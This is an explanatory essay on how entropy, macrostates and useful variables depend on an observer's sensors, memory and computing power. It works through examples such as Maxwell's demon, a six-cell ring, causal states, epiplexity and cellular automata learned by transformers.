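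His example is a box of balls, each either white or black and either charged or neutral. A simple version with four balls, one of each combination, and two on each side of the box has six possible arrangements. A camera counts the white balls on the left, and an electrometer counts the charged ones there. Each count divides the six arrangements into groups of one, four and one.

Suppose both white balls start on the left. In units of k, the camera's entropy is ln 1 = 0. The electrometer registers one charged ball on the left, which fits four arrangements, so its entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. Now someone swaps the white neutral ball with the black charged one. Both charged balls are then on the left, so the camera's entropy rises to ln 4 and the electrometer's falls to 0. Rovelli thinks even a cup breaking on the floor could be a fall in entropy for a system that coupled to the fragments in an unusual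 way.

When the result of a measurement is uncertain, an observer can use observational entropy, Šafránek and colleagues' formula that combines each macrostate's probability with its number of microstates. Start again with both white balls on the left, but exchange a random ball from the left for a random ball from the right. All four possible results leave one white ball on the left, so the camera's entropy is ln 4 ≈ 1.39. The electrometer will find zero, one or two charged balls on the left with probabilities ¼, ½ and ¼, and its entropy is

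S = −¼ ln(¼/1) − ½ ln(½/4) − ¼ ln(¼/1) ≈ 1.73

| | Camera | Electrometer |
|---|---|---|
| Both white balls on the left | 0 | 1.39 |
| After the chosen exchange | 1.39 | 0 |
| After a random exchange instead | 1.39 | 1.73 |

The random exchange raises the entropy for both instruments, although the amount always differs between them. Someone had to pick the right pair of balls to lower the entropy for the electrometer.

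Goldstein and colleagues object that a formula like this one, which averages over macrostates, gives an average entropy rather than the entropy itself. After the random exchange, the electrometer's reading will correspond to an entropy of 0 or 1.39, never 1.73. The same problem arose with the heater. The objection is fair if entropy has to be a fact about one box at one moment. But observational entropy is still a reasonable measure of an observer's uncertainty before the reading, and the discrepancy disappears afterward.

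Counting microstates gives an entropy for any variable, even a useless one. Jaynes therefore asks for variables that are related in a reproducible way, as in the gas law, while Cosma Shalizi and Cristopher Moore ask for variables whose present values can be used to predict their future values.

### Relative to resources, or relational

Robertson and Prunkl retell the mixing problem with two people. Alice has membranes that can separate the two gases, and Bob has none. When the gases mix, Alice loses the chance to extract work, so the entropy rises by R ln 2 for her. It stays the same for Bob, who couldn't have extracted that work anyway. On their view, entropy limits the work that an agent can extract with a given set of operations, so it is relative to the agent's resources. The agent doesn't have to be human, so the definition would also apply to a bacterium or a machine.

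They deny that this makes entropy subjective, and compare it to time in special relativity. The time between two events depends on the reference frame, but everyone agrees on it once the frame is specified. Similarly, Alice and Bob can agree that the entropy rises by 5.76 J/K relative to her equipment and doesn't change relative to his. Polettini and Vedovato (2013) find a similar division in *Of dice and men*. The entropy they calculate depends on an observer's prior assumptions about probability, but they can state the second law in quantities that don't depend on those assumptions.

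Robertson and Prunkl also reply to the nineteenth-century physicist James Clerk Maxwell, who held that the difference between heat and work exists only in relation to a mind. They derive heat and work from the average energies of quantum systems, and rely on quantum probabilities, which they consider the most objective in nature. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier (2026), in *Thermodynamics is not subjective, but relational*, think that appealing to quantum probability misdiagnoses the problem. In their view, thermodynamics looks subjective because it is relational, and better probabilities would not change that.

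*The role of quantum information in thermodynamics* (2015) bases its argument on passivity. It calls a state passive if no reversible quantum operation can lower its average energy.

No such operation can draw energy out of a passive state. For example, a collection of atoms with 50 per cent at energy 0, 30 per cent at energy 1 and 20 per cent at energy 3 is passive, because any reshuffling of these shares would raise the average energy. But an operation on pairs of these atoms can lower it. In 10 per cent of pairs, the first atom has energy 0 and the second has energy 3, for a total of 3, while in 9 per cent both have energy 1, for a total of 2. Exchanging these two cases lowers the average energy by 0.01 per pair. Only the states of thermal equilibrium, which physicists call Gibbs states, stay passive no matter how many copies someone combines.

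*The second law and beyond in microscopic quantum setups* (2018) stresses that passivity is a joint property of a state and an operator, such as the energy operator. If the three levels exchanged energies, the same shares might no longer be passive. Whether a state is passive with respect to an operator doesn't depend on anyone's beliefs.

The three replies to the charge of subjectivity differ over what entropy is relative to. Suppose a whifnium piston is lying in a cupboard while A1 and A2 mix. For Rovelli, entropy depends on the actual coupling, and the gas is not touching the piston, so the mixing entropy is zero. For Robertson and Prunkl, it is 5.76 J/K if fetching the piston is among the available operations. Jha and Rodríguez-Warnier treat "relational" and "means-relative" as separate categories, alongside "epistemic", so both figures could be right as answers to different questions.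 An engineer will probably want the 5.76 J/K figure, but then has to decide how far away a piston can be and still count as available. The choice between the two figures hardly matters for a tick, whose only resources are its senses and its few movements.

Mukherjee (2025), in *Spontaneous irreversibility and objective thermalization in stochastic modifications of quantum theory*, rejects any account of equilibrium that depends on a choice of observables, because an agent who lumped all microstates together would judge every system to be in equilibrium. Mukherjee proposes to change quantum theory itself, so that a large isolated system settles into equilibrium whatever anyone measures. Experiments could look for the departures from standard quantum mechanics that this change would cause. Without such evidence, the case for the change rests on the premise that whatever varies between agents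 is subjective. Robertson and Prunkl's comparison with relativity gives good reason to doubt that premise. The agent who lumps all microstates together is not mistaken, but uses a description too coarse to predict any change.

### Maxwell's demon and the price of a bit

If entropy depends on what an observer can detect and control, an observer with finer senses should be able to get more work from the same gas. Maxwell thought that energy seems to go to waste only for a being "who can lay hold of some forms of energy while others elude his grasp". He imagined another being, later called Maxwell's demon, that guards a tiny door between two chambers of gas. It lets fast molecules through in one direction and slow ones in the other. One chamber heats up and the other cools, though the demon does no work, and an engine could run on the temperature difference.

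The physicist Leo Szilard reduced the demon's job to a single molecule in a box at 300 K:

1. The demon slides a partition into the middle of the box.
2. It finds out which side the molecule is on and records the answer as 0 or 1.
3. It lets the molecule push the partition to the far end. The molecule draws heat from the surroundings and does kT ln 2 of work, or about 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ J.
4. It resets its memory to 0, ready for the next round.

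Landauer's principle states that resetting one bit raises the entropy of the surroundings by at least k ln 2. At temperature T, this releases at least kT ln 2 of heat, so the last step uses up everything gained in the third. The same holds for the argon. To sort a mole of mixed A1 and A2 back into separate halves, a demon needs one bit for each molecule, and erasing 6.02 × 10²³ bits at 300 K takes at least 1.73 kJ, the same amount of work that the sorted gases could then provide.

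A demon with a blank memory can extract work without erasing anything until the memory is full, but it gains very little. A terabyte holds 8 × 10¹² bits, which would yield about 2.3 × 10⁻⁸ J, enough to raise a milligram by about two millimetres. Finer sensing is therefore much more useful for extracting work when it reveals a variable that one piston can exploit for every molecule at once, as with whifnium, than when the observer has to keep a separate record for each molecule.

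Landauer's principle is disputed. Robertson and Prunkl describe it as gospel in parts of physics and heresy to some philosophers, and they agree with critics that some of the proofs rely on very specific mechanisms. They give more weight to evidence from engines. Maxwell thought that no law of physics ruled out his demon and that people merely lacked the skill to handle single molecules. People now have that skill, but the maximum efficiency of engines has not changed.

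An observer with finer control can still do things that look impossible to a coarser one. In Erwin Hahn's 1950 spin-echo experiment, magnetic nuclei drifted out of step until the sample had no net magnetisation. After a further pulse they came back into step, and a strong magnetisation reappeared. Jaynes calls this a gross violation of any version of the second law that ignores a system's history. Someone who had measured only the magnetisation when it was zero could not have predicted its return.

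### Does time's arrow depend on the coarse-graining?

The basic laws of motion work equally well in both directions of time, yet cups break and don't reassemble. The usual explanation is that the universe began in a state of very low entropy and has been moving towards more probable states ever since. Rovelli (2014), in *Why do we remember the past and not the future?*, suggests that the low entropy of the past may come from the variables through which we interact with the world. He conjectures that for almost any motion of a sufficiently rich system, there is a choice of variables for which the motion obeys the second law in either direction of time we pick.

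His argument starts with numbered balls moving around in a box. We could paint the balls that start in the left half red and track their average position. The entropy for this variable is low at first, because the red balls are all on the left, and rises as they spread out. If we instead paint the balls that will be in the left half at the end, the entropy for this second variable falls over time, even though every ball moves exactly as before.

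Rovelli then replaces the paint with physical interactions. He adds a small ball for every possible set of large balls, and each small ball is affected only by the average position of its own set. Ten large balls would need 1,024 small ones. At least one small ball interacts with the set that started on the left, so its surroundings have a low-entropy past. We could be in that ball's position. Life, memory and learning all require rising entropy, so creatures like us could exist only in subsystems with the right interactions, just as we could live only where there is liquid water. Stephen Wolfram, by contrast, traces the second law to observers' limited computing power.

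This proposal is meant to replace the view, held by Goldstein and colleagues, that the universe must have had very special initial conditions to produce a history with an arrow of time. They object to subjective entropy partly because it draws attention away from this requirement. Their objection about beliefs doesn't apply to Rovelli's conjecture, because his variables are physical, but the conjecture faces other difficulties.

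One objection is that the red set depends on where the balls happen to be. If someone had picked 500 balls in advance, the chance of finding all of them on the left would have been 2⁻⁵⁰⁰, or about 3 in 10¹⁵¹. The low entropy comes from choosing the set afterwards, and a different motion would need a different set. The variable resembles Goodman's "grue", whose definition also mentions a particular time. Rovelli answers that the small balls make such a variable physically real, but his model simply includes a small ball for every set. Known particles interact through a few forces that don't depend on where each particle was long ago.

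Another difficulty is that astronomers see stars burning their fuel in the same direction of time in every galaxy they observe, whereas creatures that need water can still find deserts. Rovelli could reply that astronomers observe all those galaxies through the same few variables, chiefly the energy and frequency of light, so the agreement might also come from the coupling. That reply would be convincing only if someone could describe an instrument, built from known particles and forces, that registers falling entropy where our instruments register a rise.

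## How sensors and dynamics together fix the variables an observer ends up with

An observer can assign an entropy to any grouping of microstates, even one that is useless for prediction. Shalizi and Moore's *What Is a Macrostate?* sets out a way to find the useful groupings. In their account, an observer starts with the variables its sensors measure, and the dynamics of the system, meaning the rule by which its microstates change, then determine which variables it ends up with. They argue that macrostates reflect more than an observer's ignorance, since ice melts whatever anyone knows. But they also doubt that there is only one correct grouping, because physicists describe the same fluid successfully both by its overall pressure and by its density at each point.

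### Adding variables until the present is enough

The observer starts with the groups of microstates that its sensor can tell apart, and then improves on them:

1. It checks whether the latest reading predicts future readings as well as the whole record does.
2. If the record does better, the observer adds a variable, either with a new instrument or by remembering earlier readings.
3. If two readings always lead to the same forecast, the observer merges them.
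4. It stops when the present values of its variables predict the sensor's future readings as well as any record could.

Mathematicians call a sequence a Markov process if its present value is enough in this sense:

Pr(sₜ₊₁ | …, sₜ₋₁, sₜ) = Pr(sₜ₊₁ | sₜ)

Here sₜ is the value at time t, and the bar means "given". Suppose a ball rolls along a track at constant speed and a sensor records only its position. A ball at the three-metre mark could be moving toward the four-metre mark or the two-metre mark, so its position alone is not a Markov process, but its position and velocity together are.

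An observer's memory can often replace an instrument. How an iron magnet responds to a magnetic field depends on the fields applied to it earlier. A physicist can make the same predictions from a record of those fields as from a measurement of the iron's current magnetisation. An observer can also sometimes choose which variable to add to an incomplete description. Someone who knows the pressure and volume of a gas can complete the description with either its temperature or its number of molecules.

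The observer's final groups are causal states. Two histories h and h′ belong to the same causal state if they give the same forecast:

h ~ h′ if and only if Pr(future | h) = Pr(future | h′)

Statistical complexity is the Shannon entropy of the causal states, C = −Σ p(c) log₂ p(c), where p(c) is the probability of causal state c. It measures how many bits about the past an observer must keep to predict as well as possible.

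Shalizi and the physicist James Crutchfield had earlier proved that causal states are the coarsest groups that lose no predictive power. Any other grouping that predicts the readings equally well splits causal states into smaller pieces, so it needs at least as much memory. For given sensors, the procedure therefore has only one coarsest grouping at which it can stop.

The merging step matters when a sensor makes distinctions that have no consequences. In some liquid crystals, rod-shaped molecules line up, and a physicist might describe their direction with an arrow. The molecules are the same at both ends, so the choice of which way the arrow points is arbitrary, and the physicist predicts just as well after merging opposite arrows. Shalizi and Moore also imagine measuring the pressure and energy of a litre of gas once a year. The molecules mix so thoroughly between readings that one reading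 doesn't help predict the next, so the observer has only a single causal state.

### An object that steps round six cells

Imagine six cells in a ring, numbered clockwise from 0 to 5. An object is equally likely to start in any cell, and it moves one cell clockwise at each time step. Three observers watch it with different sensors.

| What the sensor registers | Readings from cell 0 | Causal states | Statistical complexity |
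|---|---|---|---|
| Whether the cell is odd or even | 0, 1, 0, 1, 0, 1 | 2 | log₂ 2 = 1 bit |
| Position modulo 3 (the remainder after dividing by 3) | 0, 1, 2, 0, 1, 2 | 3 | log₂ 3 ≈ 1.585 bits |
| Whether the object is at cell 0 | 1, 0, 0, 0, 0, 0 | 6 | log₂ 6 ≈ 2.585 bits |

The odd-or-even observer and the modulo-3 observer each predict their own readings perfectly, but neither can work out what the other will read. An even cell, for instance, could be 0, 2 or 4, which leave remainders of 0, 2 and 1 when divided by 3. The two observers watch the same object but have no variable in common. Neither has a reason to look for the variable it lacks, because an observer following this procedure adds variables only when its predictions fall short. If they pooled their readings, they could identify the cell every time.

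The third observer has the least informative sensor but can learn the most. Once the sensor fires, the observer can work out exactly where the object is by counting ticks. If the observer's memory is too short, the firings look partly random. The table below shows how much uncertainty remains about the next reading for different memory lengths.

| Earlier readings remembered | Memory used (bits) | Uncertainty about the next reading (bits) |
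|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.650 |
| 1 | 0.650 | 0.602 |
| 2 | 1.252 | 0.541 |
| 3 | 1.792 | 0.459 |
| 4 | 2.252 | 0.333 |
| 5 | 2.585 | 0 |

Without memory, the observer knows only that the sensor fires one time in six, so its uncertainty about the next reading is −(1/6) log₂(1/6) − (5/6) log₂(5/6) ≈ 0.650 bits. Remembering one reading helps only immediately after a firing, when the next reading is certain to be 0. In the other five-sixths of cases, the sensor fires with probability 1/5, which leaves 0.722 bits of uncertainty, so the average is (5/6) × 0.722 ≈ 0.602 bits.

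The object's motion contains no randomness, but it looks random to an observer who misses its regularities. Crutchfield and Feldman argue in *Regularities Unseen, Randomness Observed* that this happens in general. They distinguish this apparent randomness from unpredictability in the system itself, such as chaotic motion that magnifies tiny differences.

An observer with no memory could instead add an instrument that gives a different reading in each of cells 1 to 5. Its reading at cell 0 could match any of those five, so there are five suitable designs, all of which lead to the same six states.

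The variables also depend on how often the observer looks. If the three observers look only at every second tick, the object moves two cells between looks. The odd-or-even reading never changes, so the observer with that sensor would take it for a fixed property of the object, like a colour. The modulo-3 reading runs 0, 2, 1, so to that observer the object seems to move backwards, as wagon wheels do in old films. The third sensor fires at every third look if the object started in an even cell, and never if it started in an odd one. The observer with this sensor can no longer tell cells 1, 3 and 5 apart, so it has only four causal states left, with a complexity of 1.792 bits.

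There are 203 ways to sort six cells into groups, and each is a possible sensor. If an observer takes a reading at every tick and has enough memory, 197 of these sensors let it distinguish all six cells. Four let it track only the position modulo 3, one lets it track only whether the position is odd or even, and one gives the same reading everywhere, so the observer ends up with a single state. The strongest form of the convergence claim therefore fails even in this tiny world, although most sensors lead to the same variables. That majority is weak evidence for convergence, since neither evolution nor engineers pick sensors at random.

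### Groupings that come from the dynamics

In *Coarse grains*, Schulman and Gaveau try to derive groups of microstates without starting from a sensor. They put two microstates in the same group if the system gets from one to the other quickly. One of their measures of distance is −ln p, where p is the probability that a system in one microstate will be in the other after t steps.

Their simplest example is a particle on a ring of sites that is equally likely to step in either direction. The calculation uses only the probabilities of moving from site to site. For a large ring, another of their measures gives

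d² = |x − y| / (1 − α)

where x and y are positions on the ring and α is the probability that the particle stays where it is. Sites that are neighbours in space come out as neighbours in the dynamics, so the grouping recovers the layout of the ring. Schulman and Gaveau expect this to hold widely because particles mostly affect what is close to them.

They also sorted the 64 possible arrangements of six tiny magnets, each pointing up or down, into fourteen groups, using only the probabilities of moving between arrangements. At the higher of two temperatures, in each of eight groups, all the arrangements had the same magnetisation, which is the number of magnets pointing up minus the number pointing down. In each of the other six groups, the magnetisation varied by no more than the effect of flipping one magnet. Magnetisation, a standard variable in physics, thus came out of the dynamics without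 anyone specifying it.

The result depends on t. On a ring of 50 sites, with t = 10, the particle can't reach sites more than ten steps away, so sites that far apart never share a group. With t = 1,000, the particle is almost equally likely to be at any site, so the distance −ln p ranges only from 3.87 to 3.96. All 50 sites may then merge into one group, leaving a slow observer with no use for position on this ring.

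The method also works only if some changes in the system are much slower than others. It gives no useful groups for the six cells, because the object goes round them at one steady pace. Schulman and Gaveau don't claim that their measure of distance is the only reasonable one.

The method still depends on the observer. Schulman and Gaveau consider one observer who groups all carbon atoms together and another who separates carbon-12 from carbon-14. They conclude that the dynamics have to include the observer, because an instrument that separates the isotopes does so by interacting with them. As with the whifnium piston, a new instrument adds a physical process. Still, the examples give a reason to expect observers with similar time scales to find position useful wherever interactions are local.

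### What a prediction is for and what it costs

The best possible forecast may not justify the amount of information an observer must store to make it. Shalizi and Moore take a cubic centimetre of argon and compare how much information an observer must store with how much of it helps predict the future. At fixed temperature, pressure and number of molecules, only the energy fluctuates, and specifying it takes 33.3 bits. Of these, 28.9 bits are information about the energy a millisecond later, so the efficiency, the ratio of the two, is 0.87. Specifying the microstate takes 6.6 × 10²⁰ bits, and only half of them help predict the microstate a nanosecond later. Shalizi and Moore say that a coarser set of variables "emerges" from a finer one if an observer can predict the coarser set more efficiently.

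Wolpert, Grochow and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal high-level descriptions of dynamical systems*, make the observer's goals and costs explicit. A scientist first chooses a quantity to predict, and then looks for three rules:

- one that compresses the microstate into a few variables
- one that moves those variables forward in time
- one that turns them into a prediction of the chosen quantity

The best combination has the lowest total cost, counting errors, measurement and calculation.

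It takes 6,000 numbers to describe the positions and velocities of 1,000 birds in a flock. Someone who wants to know only where the centre of the flock will be might manage with fifteen: three for the position of the centre, three for the flock's momentum and nine for its shape. Whether fifteen are enough depends on how the birds respond to each other. To follow one bird, they would need a different description.

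Wolpert and colleagues object to tests that check only whether a variable predicts itself. A variable that never changes passes such a test, and so does pure noise, since no extra detail helps to predict it. Causal states must predict the sensor's readings, which rules out the constant variable unless the sensor itself is stuck. But their definition gives every reading equal weight and includes no penalty for using memory.

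We can extend the six-cell example by penalizing the observer for both the memory it uses and the uncertainty left in its predictions. An observer whose sensor fires at cell 0 can use 2.585 bits of memory to remove 0.650 bits of uncertainty from each prediction. If the penalty for a bit of memory is more than about a quarter of the penalty for a bit of uncertainty, the observer does best to remember nothing and treat the firings as chance. If it is less, the observer does best to remember five readings. Remembering one to four readings is never best, because it takes up a lot of memory and removes little uncertainty. Two observers with the same sensor but different penalties could therefore model the object very differently, one as a perfect clock and the other as something like a die.

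Wolpert and colleagues suggest that the same problem arises in the evolution of brains, which have to predict what matters for survival while using little energy. This is plausible, but they offer it as motivation and don't test it.

### Levels that run independently of the details

Computer programs give the same result on different chips, as long as the chips work. Rosas, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *Software in the natural world*, ask when a natural system has a level that is independent of its details in the same way. They define three kinds of closure:

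- **Information closure:** someone who knows the level's own history can't predict its future any better by also knowing the microscopic history.
- **Causal closure:** every difference in the microscopic past that affects the level's future shows up in the level's own history.
- **Computational closure:** the level's causal states are groups of the microscopic causal states.

There is a proof that information closure and causal closure always go together. For a variable that depends only on the current microstate, either one implies computational closure, but a level can have computational closure without the other two.

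One example is a gas of n molecules in two connected chambers. At each step, one molecule is picked at random and changes sides with probability q. If z molecules are on the left, that number falls by one with probability qz/n and rises by one with probability q(n − z)/n. These probabilities depend only on how many molecules are on each side, not on which ones, so the count is a closed level. Setting the present count therefore gives as much control as possible over the future count.

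These dynamics also fit the four-molecule gas from the start of this report. The person's count of molecules on the left is closed. So is the bacterium's variable, because molecule A changes sides with probability q/4 at each step wherever the others are. The person and the bacterium could each work out complete laws for their own variable without the other's. Unlike the two observers of the six cells, they share some information, since a count of four means A is on the left.

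Rosas and colleagues acknowledge that a level of pure noise is also informationally closed. They therefore compare causal states instead of the variables themselves. Noise has only one causal state, so it counts as trivial, and two variables that carry the same information count as one level. In the six-cell world, this reduces the 203 groupings to the four outcomes already described.

Rosas (2025), in *Symmetries at the origin of hierarchical emergence*, explains where such levels can come from. A system has a symmetry if some rearrangement of its states leaves the rules of motion unchanged. Rosas proves that if we group the states that such rearrangements turn into each other, we get a closed level. The rules for the six cells stay the same if we rotate the ring:

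| Rotations allowed | Groups of cells | Variable |
|---|---|---|
| None | Each cell by itself | Exact position |
| By three cells | {0, 3}, {1, 4}, {2, 5} | Position modulo 3 |
| By two cells, repeated | {0, 2, 4}, {1, 3, 5} | Odd or even |
| By one cell, repeated | All six together | None |

Rosas tested the idea on Hopfield networks, simple models of memory in which every neuron connects to every other and the activity settles into a stored pattern. The networks had 20 × 20 neurons and stored the letters G, J and R in every rotation and reflection. Grouping patterns by symmetry gives variables such as which letter the network is recalling, regardless of its orientation. These variables predicted their own values 250 steps later much better than random groupings of the same size did.

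This result suggests a weaker form of the convergence claim. The closed levels of a system are the same for everyone, but an observer's sensors and memory determine which of them it finds. If a system had only a few closed levels, observers would often find the same ones. The six cells have very few, but nobody has counted the closed levels of a system like a forest.

### Sensors, data and memory in real observers

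All of this work on causal states takes the sensors as given. Once an observer has chosen what to measure, the dynamics determine its causal states, but they don't determine that choice. As Shalizi and Moore put it, "Nature has no preferred questions". To explain why ticks respond to butyric acid and not to the colour of a deer, a biologist has to look at how ticks feed and evolve.

The proofs also assume that the observer knows the exact probability of every future given every past. Shalizi and Moore cite methods that find the correct causal states from enough measurements, but the number needed can be very large. A sensor with two possible readings can produce 2²⁰, or about a million, different histories of twenty readings. If all were equally likely, an observer would need roughly a hundred million examples to see each one about a hundred times. Rosas and colleagues say the main obstacle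 to using their theory on real data is the difficulty of estimating large sets of causal states.

An observer with less data or memory than an ideal predictor may settle on variables that aren't causal states. The proofs establish what an ideal predictor would use, but experiments are needed to find out whether a real one comes close. In some experiments, transformers, the neural networks behind large language models, have learned to encode probability forecasts for the hidden states of the process that produced their training data.

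Shalizi and Moore also admit that they can't explain why a few variables are useful in almost every system. Temperature, for instance, is useful for gases, magnets and living cells, though their microscopic workings have little in common. The theory is used to find the right variables for one system and one set of sensors at a time, so it gives no reason to expect the same variable to recur across systems. An explanation would matter for the convergence claim because observers with very different senses are most likely to share these widely useful variables.

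## What limited computing power hides and what it reveals

The observers of the six-cell world could run short of memory, but they could calculate without limit. To an observer with a limited number of processing steps, some perfectly regular sequences look like noise. Such an observer may also need concepts that an unlimited one could do without.

### Strings that only look random

A pseudorandom generator is a program that stretches a short random string, the seed, into a much longer one. The software library JAX, for example, makes its random numbers by encrypting 1, 2, 3 and so on, with the seed as the key. Suppose a generator turns a seed of 128 bits into a million bits. An observer with unlimited computing power can run the generator on every possible seed and compare the results with the bits it has seen. After 200 bits, almost certainly only one seed still fits, and the observer can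 predict the other 999,800 bits without error. But there are 2¹²⁸ possible seeds (about 3.4 × 10³⁸), so a machine that tried a billion billion every second would need about ten trillion years to try them all.

A good generator leaves no useful shortcut. Cryptographers call G pseudorandom if every feasible test D satisfies

|Pr(D accepts G(s)) − Pr(D accepts u)| < ε

Here s is a random seed of k bits, u is a truly random string as long as the output, and ε shrinks faster than any fixed power of 1/k as k grows. A test is feasible if its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of k. Equivalently, no feasible predictor can guess the next bit noticeably better than a coin toss.

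Nobody has proved that such generators exist, but they exist if one-way functions do. These are functions that are easy to compute but infeasible to reverse. Multiplying two large primes is a likely example, since nobody has published a fast way for ordinary computers to recover the primes from the product.

The million bits have causal states like any other sequence. An observer that knew the seed could store it in 128 bits, track its position in the string and predict every bit perfectly. The proof that causal states are the best groups to use still holds, but no observer with a feasible amount of computing power could find them.

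### Splitting data into structure and noise

Shannon's entropy for the generator's output is at most 128 bits, because only the seed is uncertain. That figure is no help to an observer who can't recover the seed. Finzi, Qiu and colleagues (2026), in *From Entropy to Epiplexity*, therefore define two quantities that depend on the observer's computing time. They consider every program P that assigns probabilities to the possible data and finishes within T steps, and choose the one that gives the shortest total description:

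P* = the program that minimises |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)]

The length of the program in bits is |P|. The other term is the average number of bits needed to specify the data X with the program's help, since an outcome of probability p takes log₂ 1/p bits. The two parts of the best description then get separate names:

- **Epiplexity**, S_T(X) = |P*|, is the structure that the observer can learn.
- **Time-bounded entropy**, H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)], is what still looks random to it.

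In the efficient code for Dennett's frame B, for instance, the 40-bit rule for the bars is structure and the 422 bits of exceptions are noise. Unlike Dennett's test, epiplexity counts only programs that the observer has time to run.

| Source of a million bits | Observer | Epiplexity | Time-bounded entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0101… or 1010…, equally likely | Feasible | Small | 1 bit |
| Tosses of a fair coin | Any | Small | 1,000,000 bits |
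| Generator with a 128-bit seed | Feasible | Small | About 1,000,000 bits |
| Generator with a 128-bit seed | Unlimited | Small | About 128 bits |

No row of the table has high epiplexity, and it is hard to prove that anything does. Finzi and colleagues show that if one-way functions exist, the epiplexity of some sources grows at least as fast as the logarithm of the amount of data. The base-2 logarithm rises only from about 20 for a million bits to about 30 for a billion. The evidence for large amounts of learnable structure comes from training neural networks.

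Nobody can search through all programs, so researchers estimate epiplexity and time-bounded entropy from training runs. A network's loss on each new example measures, in bits, how poorly the network predicted it. The simpler estimate of epiplexity adds up how far the loss on each example exceeds the final loss. If the losses are 5, 3, 2 and 2 bits, the estimate is 3 + 1 + 0 + 0 = 4 bits. Noise gives an estimate near zero because the loss never falls, and a simple pattern gives a low one because the loss falls at once. The estimate is high when the loss keeps falling for a long time. Multiplying the final loss by the number of examples in the dataset gives the estimate of time-bounded entropy.

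The more rigorous estimate uses two networks. A student network trains on examples generated by a teacher network, and the number of bits needed to encode each example is the amount by which the student's predictions fall short of the teacher's. The total is the length of an actual description of the student, because anyone with those bits could repeat its training. This estimate takes two to ten times as long to compute as the simpler one. The simpler estimate is usually several times larger, but the two mostly rank datasets in a similar order, so the rankings are more reliable than the bit counts.

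*A Thermodynamic Theory of Learning I* (2026) points out that epiplexity measures how much structure is available, not what it takes to learn it. This matters for real observers because a short, fast program for predicting prey is no use to an animal whose ancestors never evolved it.

### Two similar rules, one of them learnable

Finzi and colleagues tested the measures on elementary cellular automata, which are rows of cells that each hold 0 or 1. At every step, each cell's new value depends only on its old value and those of its two neighbours. A rule sets the new value for each of the eight possible patterns of three cells, so there are 2⁸ = 256 rules, numbered from 0 to 255.

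Transformers with one to nine layers were trained to look at a row of 64 cells and predict the row 48 steps later. The estimates are for a test set of 100 million cells. Before each example, the rule had run for 1,000 steps from a random start, which removed short-lived patterns.

| Rule | A cell's new value | Time-bounded entropy | Epiplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | The opposite of its left neighbour | Low | Low |
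| 30 | Its left neighbour's value, flipped if the cell or its right neighbour is 1 | High | Low |
| 54 | Its own value, flipped if either neighbour is 1 | Medium | High |

Rule 15 is easy because the 48 flips cancel out, so the final row is the original one moved 48 places to the right. The networks made no progress on rule 30 but kept improving on rule 54 as they trained, even though the formulas for the two rules are almost the same. The length of a law is therefore a poor guide to how much a limited observer can learn from its effects.

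The result for rule 30 depends less on total computing time than it seems to. Simulating 48 steps of 64 cells takes only 3,072 cell updates, and the largest network performs roughly 57 million arithmetic operations for every cell it predicts. But it has too few layers to apply the rule 48 times in sequence. So two observers that perform the same number of operations can find different things random if one can do more of them in sequence.

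### Learning more than the rule contains

An observer may also have to learn something that the source of its data never used. The AI researcher Ilya Sutskever gives the example of a murder mystery. The novelist can pick the culprit first and write the clues afterwards, but a reader who wants to predict the murderer's name has to reason from the clues.

Finzi and colleagues built a small version of this with rule 30. They trained a network to predict what a row of 32 cells would become after four steps, with up to five of the starting cells hidden. With h cells hidden, the loss settled at h bits, the lowest value possible, but the computing power needed to get there grew exponentially with h. This growth would be expected if the network tries all 2ʰ ways of filling in the hidden cells and rejects those that don't fit the part of the answer it has already been given. Epiplexity also rose with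 h, although the program that made the data only ran the rule and deleted some cells.

Two observers with limited computing power can also learn different things from the same facts if they meet them in a different order. In Shannon's theory, the moves of a chess game and its final position give the same total information whichever comes first. The researchers trained networks on chess games in both orders. Those that saw the final position first had to work out which moves could have led to it, and they ended with a higher loss but also a higher epiplexity. After further training on 50,000 examples, they were as good as the other networks at chess puzzles and clearly better at judging which side was winning.

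### Gliders and brute force

In Conway's Game of Life, each cell of a square grid is alive or dead and has eight neighbours. A live cell survives if two or three of its neighbours are alive, and a dead cell comes to life if exactly three are. Some patterns, such as a two-by-two block of live cells, stay in place. A glider, which has five live cells, changes shape and after four steps reappears one cell further along a diagonal.

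Suppose an observer wants to know where a lone glider will be after 2,000 steps on a grid of 1,000 by 1,000 cells. Updating every cell at every step takes two billion updates. An observer that knows a glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps can instead divide 2,000 by 4 and move it 500 cells along its diagonal. This shortcut works only if nothing is in the way. To handle crowded grids, the observer also has to learn what happens when a glider hits a block or another glider. Each new kind of pattern makes its description of the world longer, whereas an observer with unlimited computing power needs only the rule for updating cells.

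Finzi and colleagues looked for the same trade-off in rule 54, which also has gliders. They trained some networks to predict the row 64 steps ahead directly, and others to write out intermediate rows first. Writing out two, four or eight rows gave no advantage, but writing out sixteen, one for every fourth step, eventually did.

At low computing budgets, the networks that predicted directly gave the shorter total description, and their epiplexity rose as they got more computing power. Beyond a certain budget, the networks that worked step by step suddenly gave the shorter one, and the epiplexity of the best description dropped sharply. This is probably because the direct networks had learned a growing collection of gliders and collisions, while the step-by-step networks had learned the rule and ran it. But this explanation is inferred from description lengths, and the experiment didn't test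 whether any network represented a glider.

Chess seems to show the same pattern. A short program could play perfectly by examining every possible continuation, given enough time. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself, doesn't examine every continuation, but it has tens of millions of adjustable numbers. Human players also rely on shortcuts, such as rough values for the pieces, which are not part of the rules.

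### Are objects a product of poverty?

If only a limited observer needs gliders, then objects may exist only for observers with too little computing power to do without them. The rule 54 experiment gives this view some support, because the extra structure disappeared from the best description once the networks had enough computing power to simulate the automaton.

Limited computing power explains why an observer needs a shortcut, but not why the shortcut works. The networks that failed on rule 30 were just as limited as those that succeeded on rule 54, but they learned no usable pattern. A glider moves one cell every four steps whether or not anyone uses the fact, and an observer who expected it to move two would be wrong. Even an observer with unlimited computing power needs the concept of a glider to count the gliders on the grid.

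We also have no observer with abundant computing power to compare ourselves with. Finzi and colleagues suggest that a program might predict natural data by simulating basic physics, but that probably nothing that could physically exist would be able to run it. If so, every real mind would need shortcuts of some kind.

This doesn't settle whether they would need the same ones. Epiplexity measures how much structure an observer has learned, not what the structure is about, so two networks could have equal epiplexity and share no variables. The direct networks also seem to have learned more patterns as their budgets grew, so even observers of the same design may differ in how many kinds of object they recognise.

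### Coarse predictions for unpredictable rules

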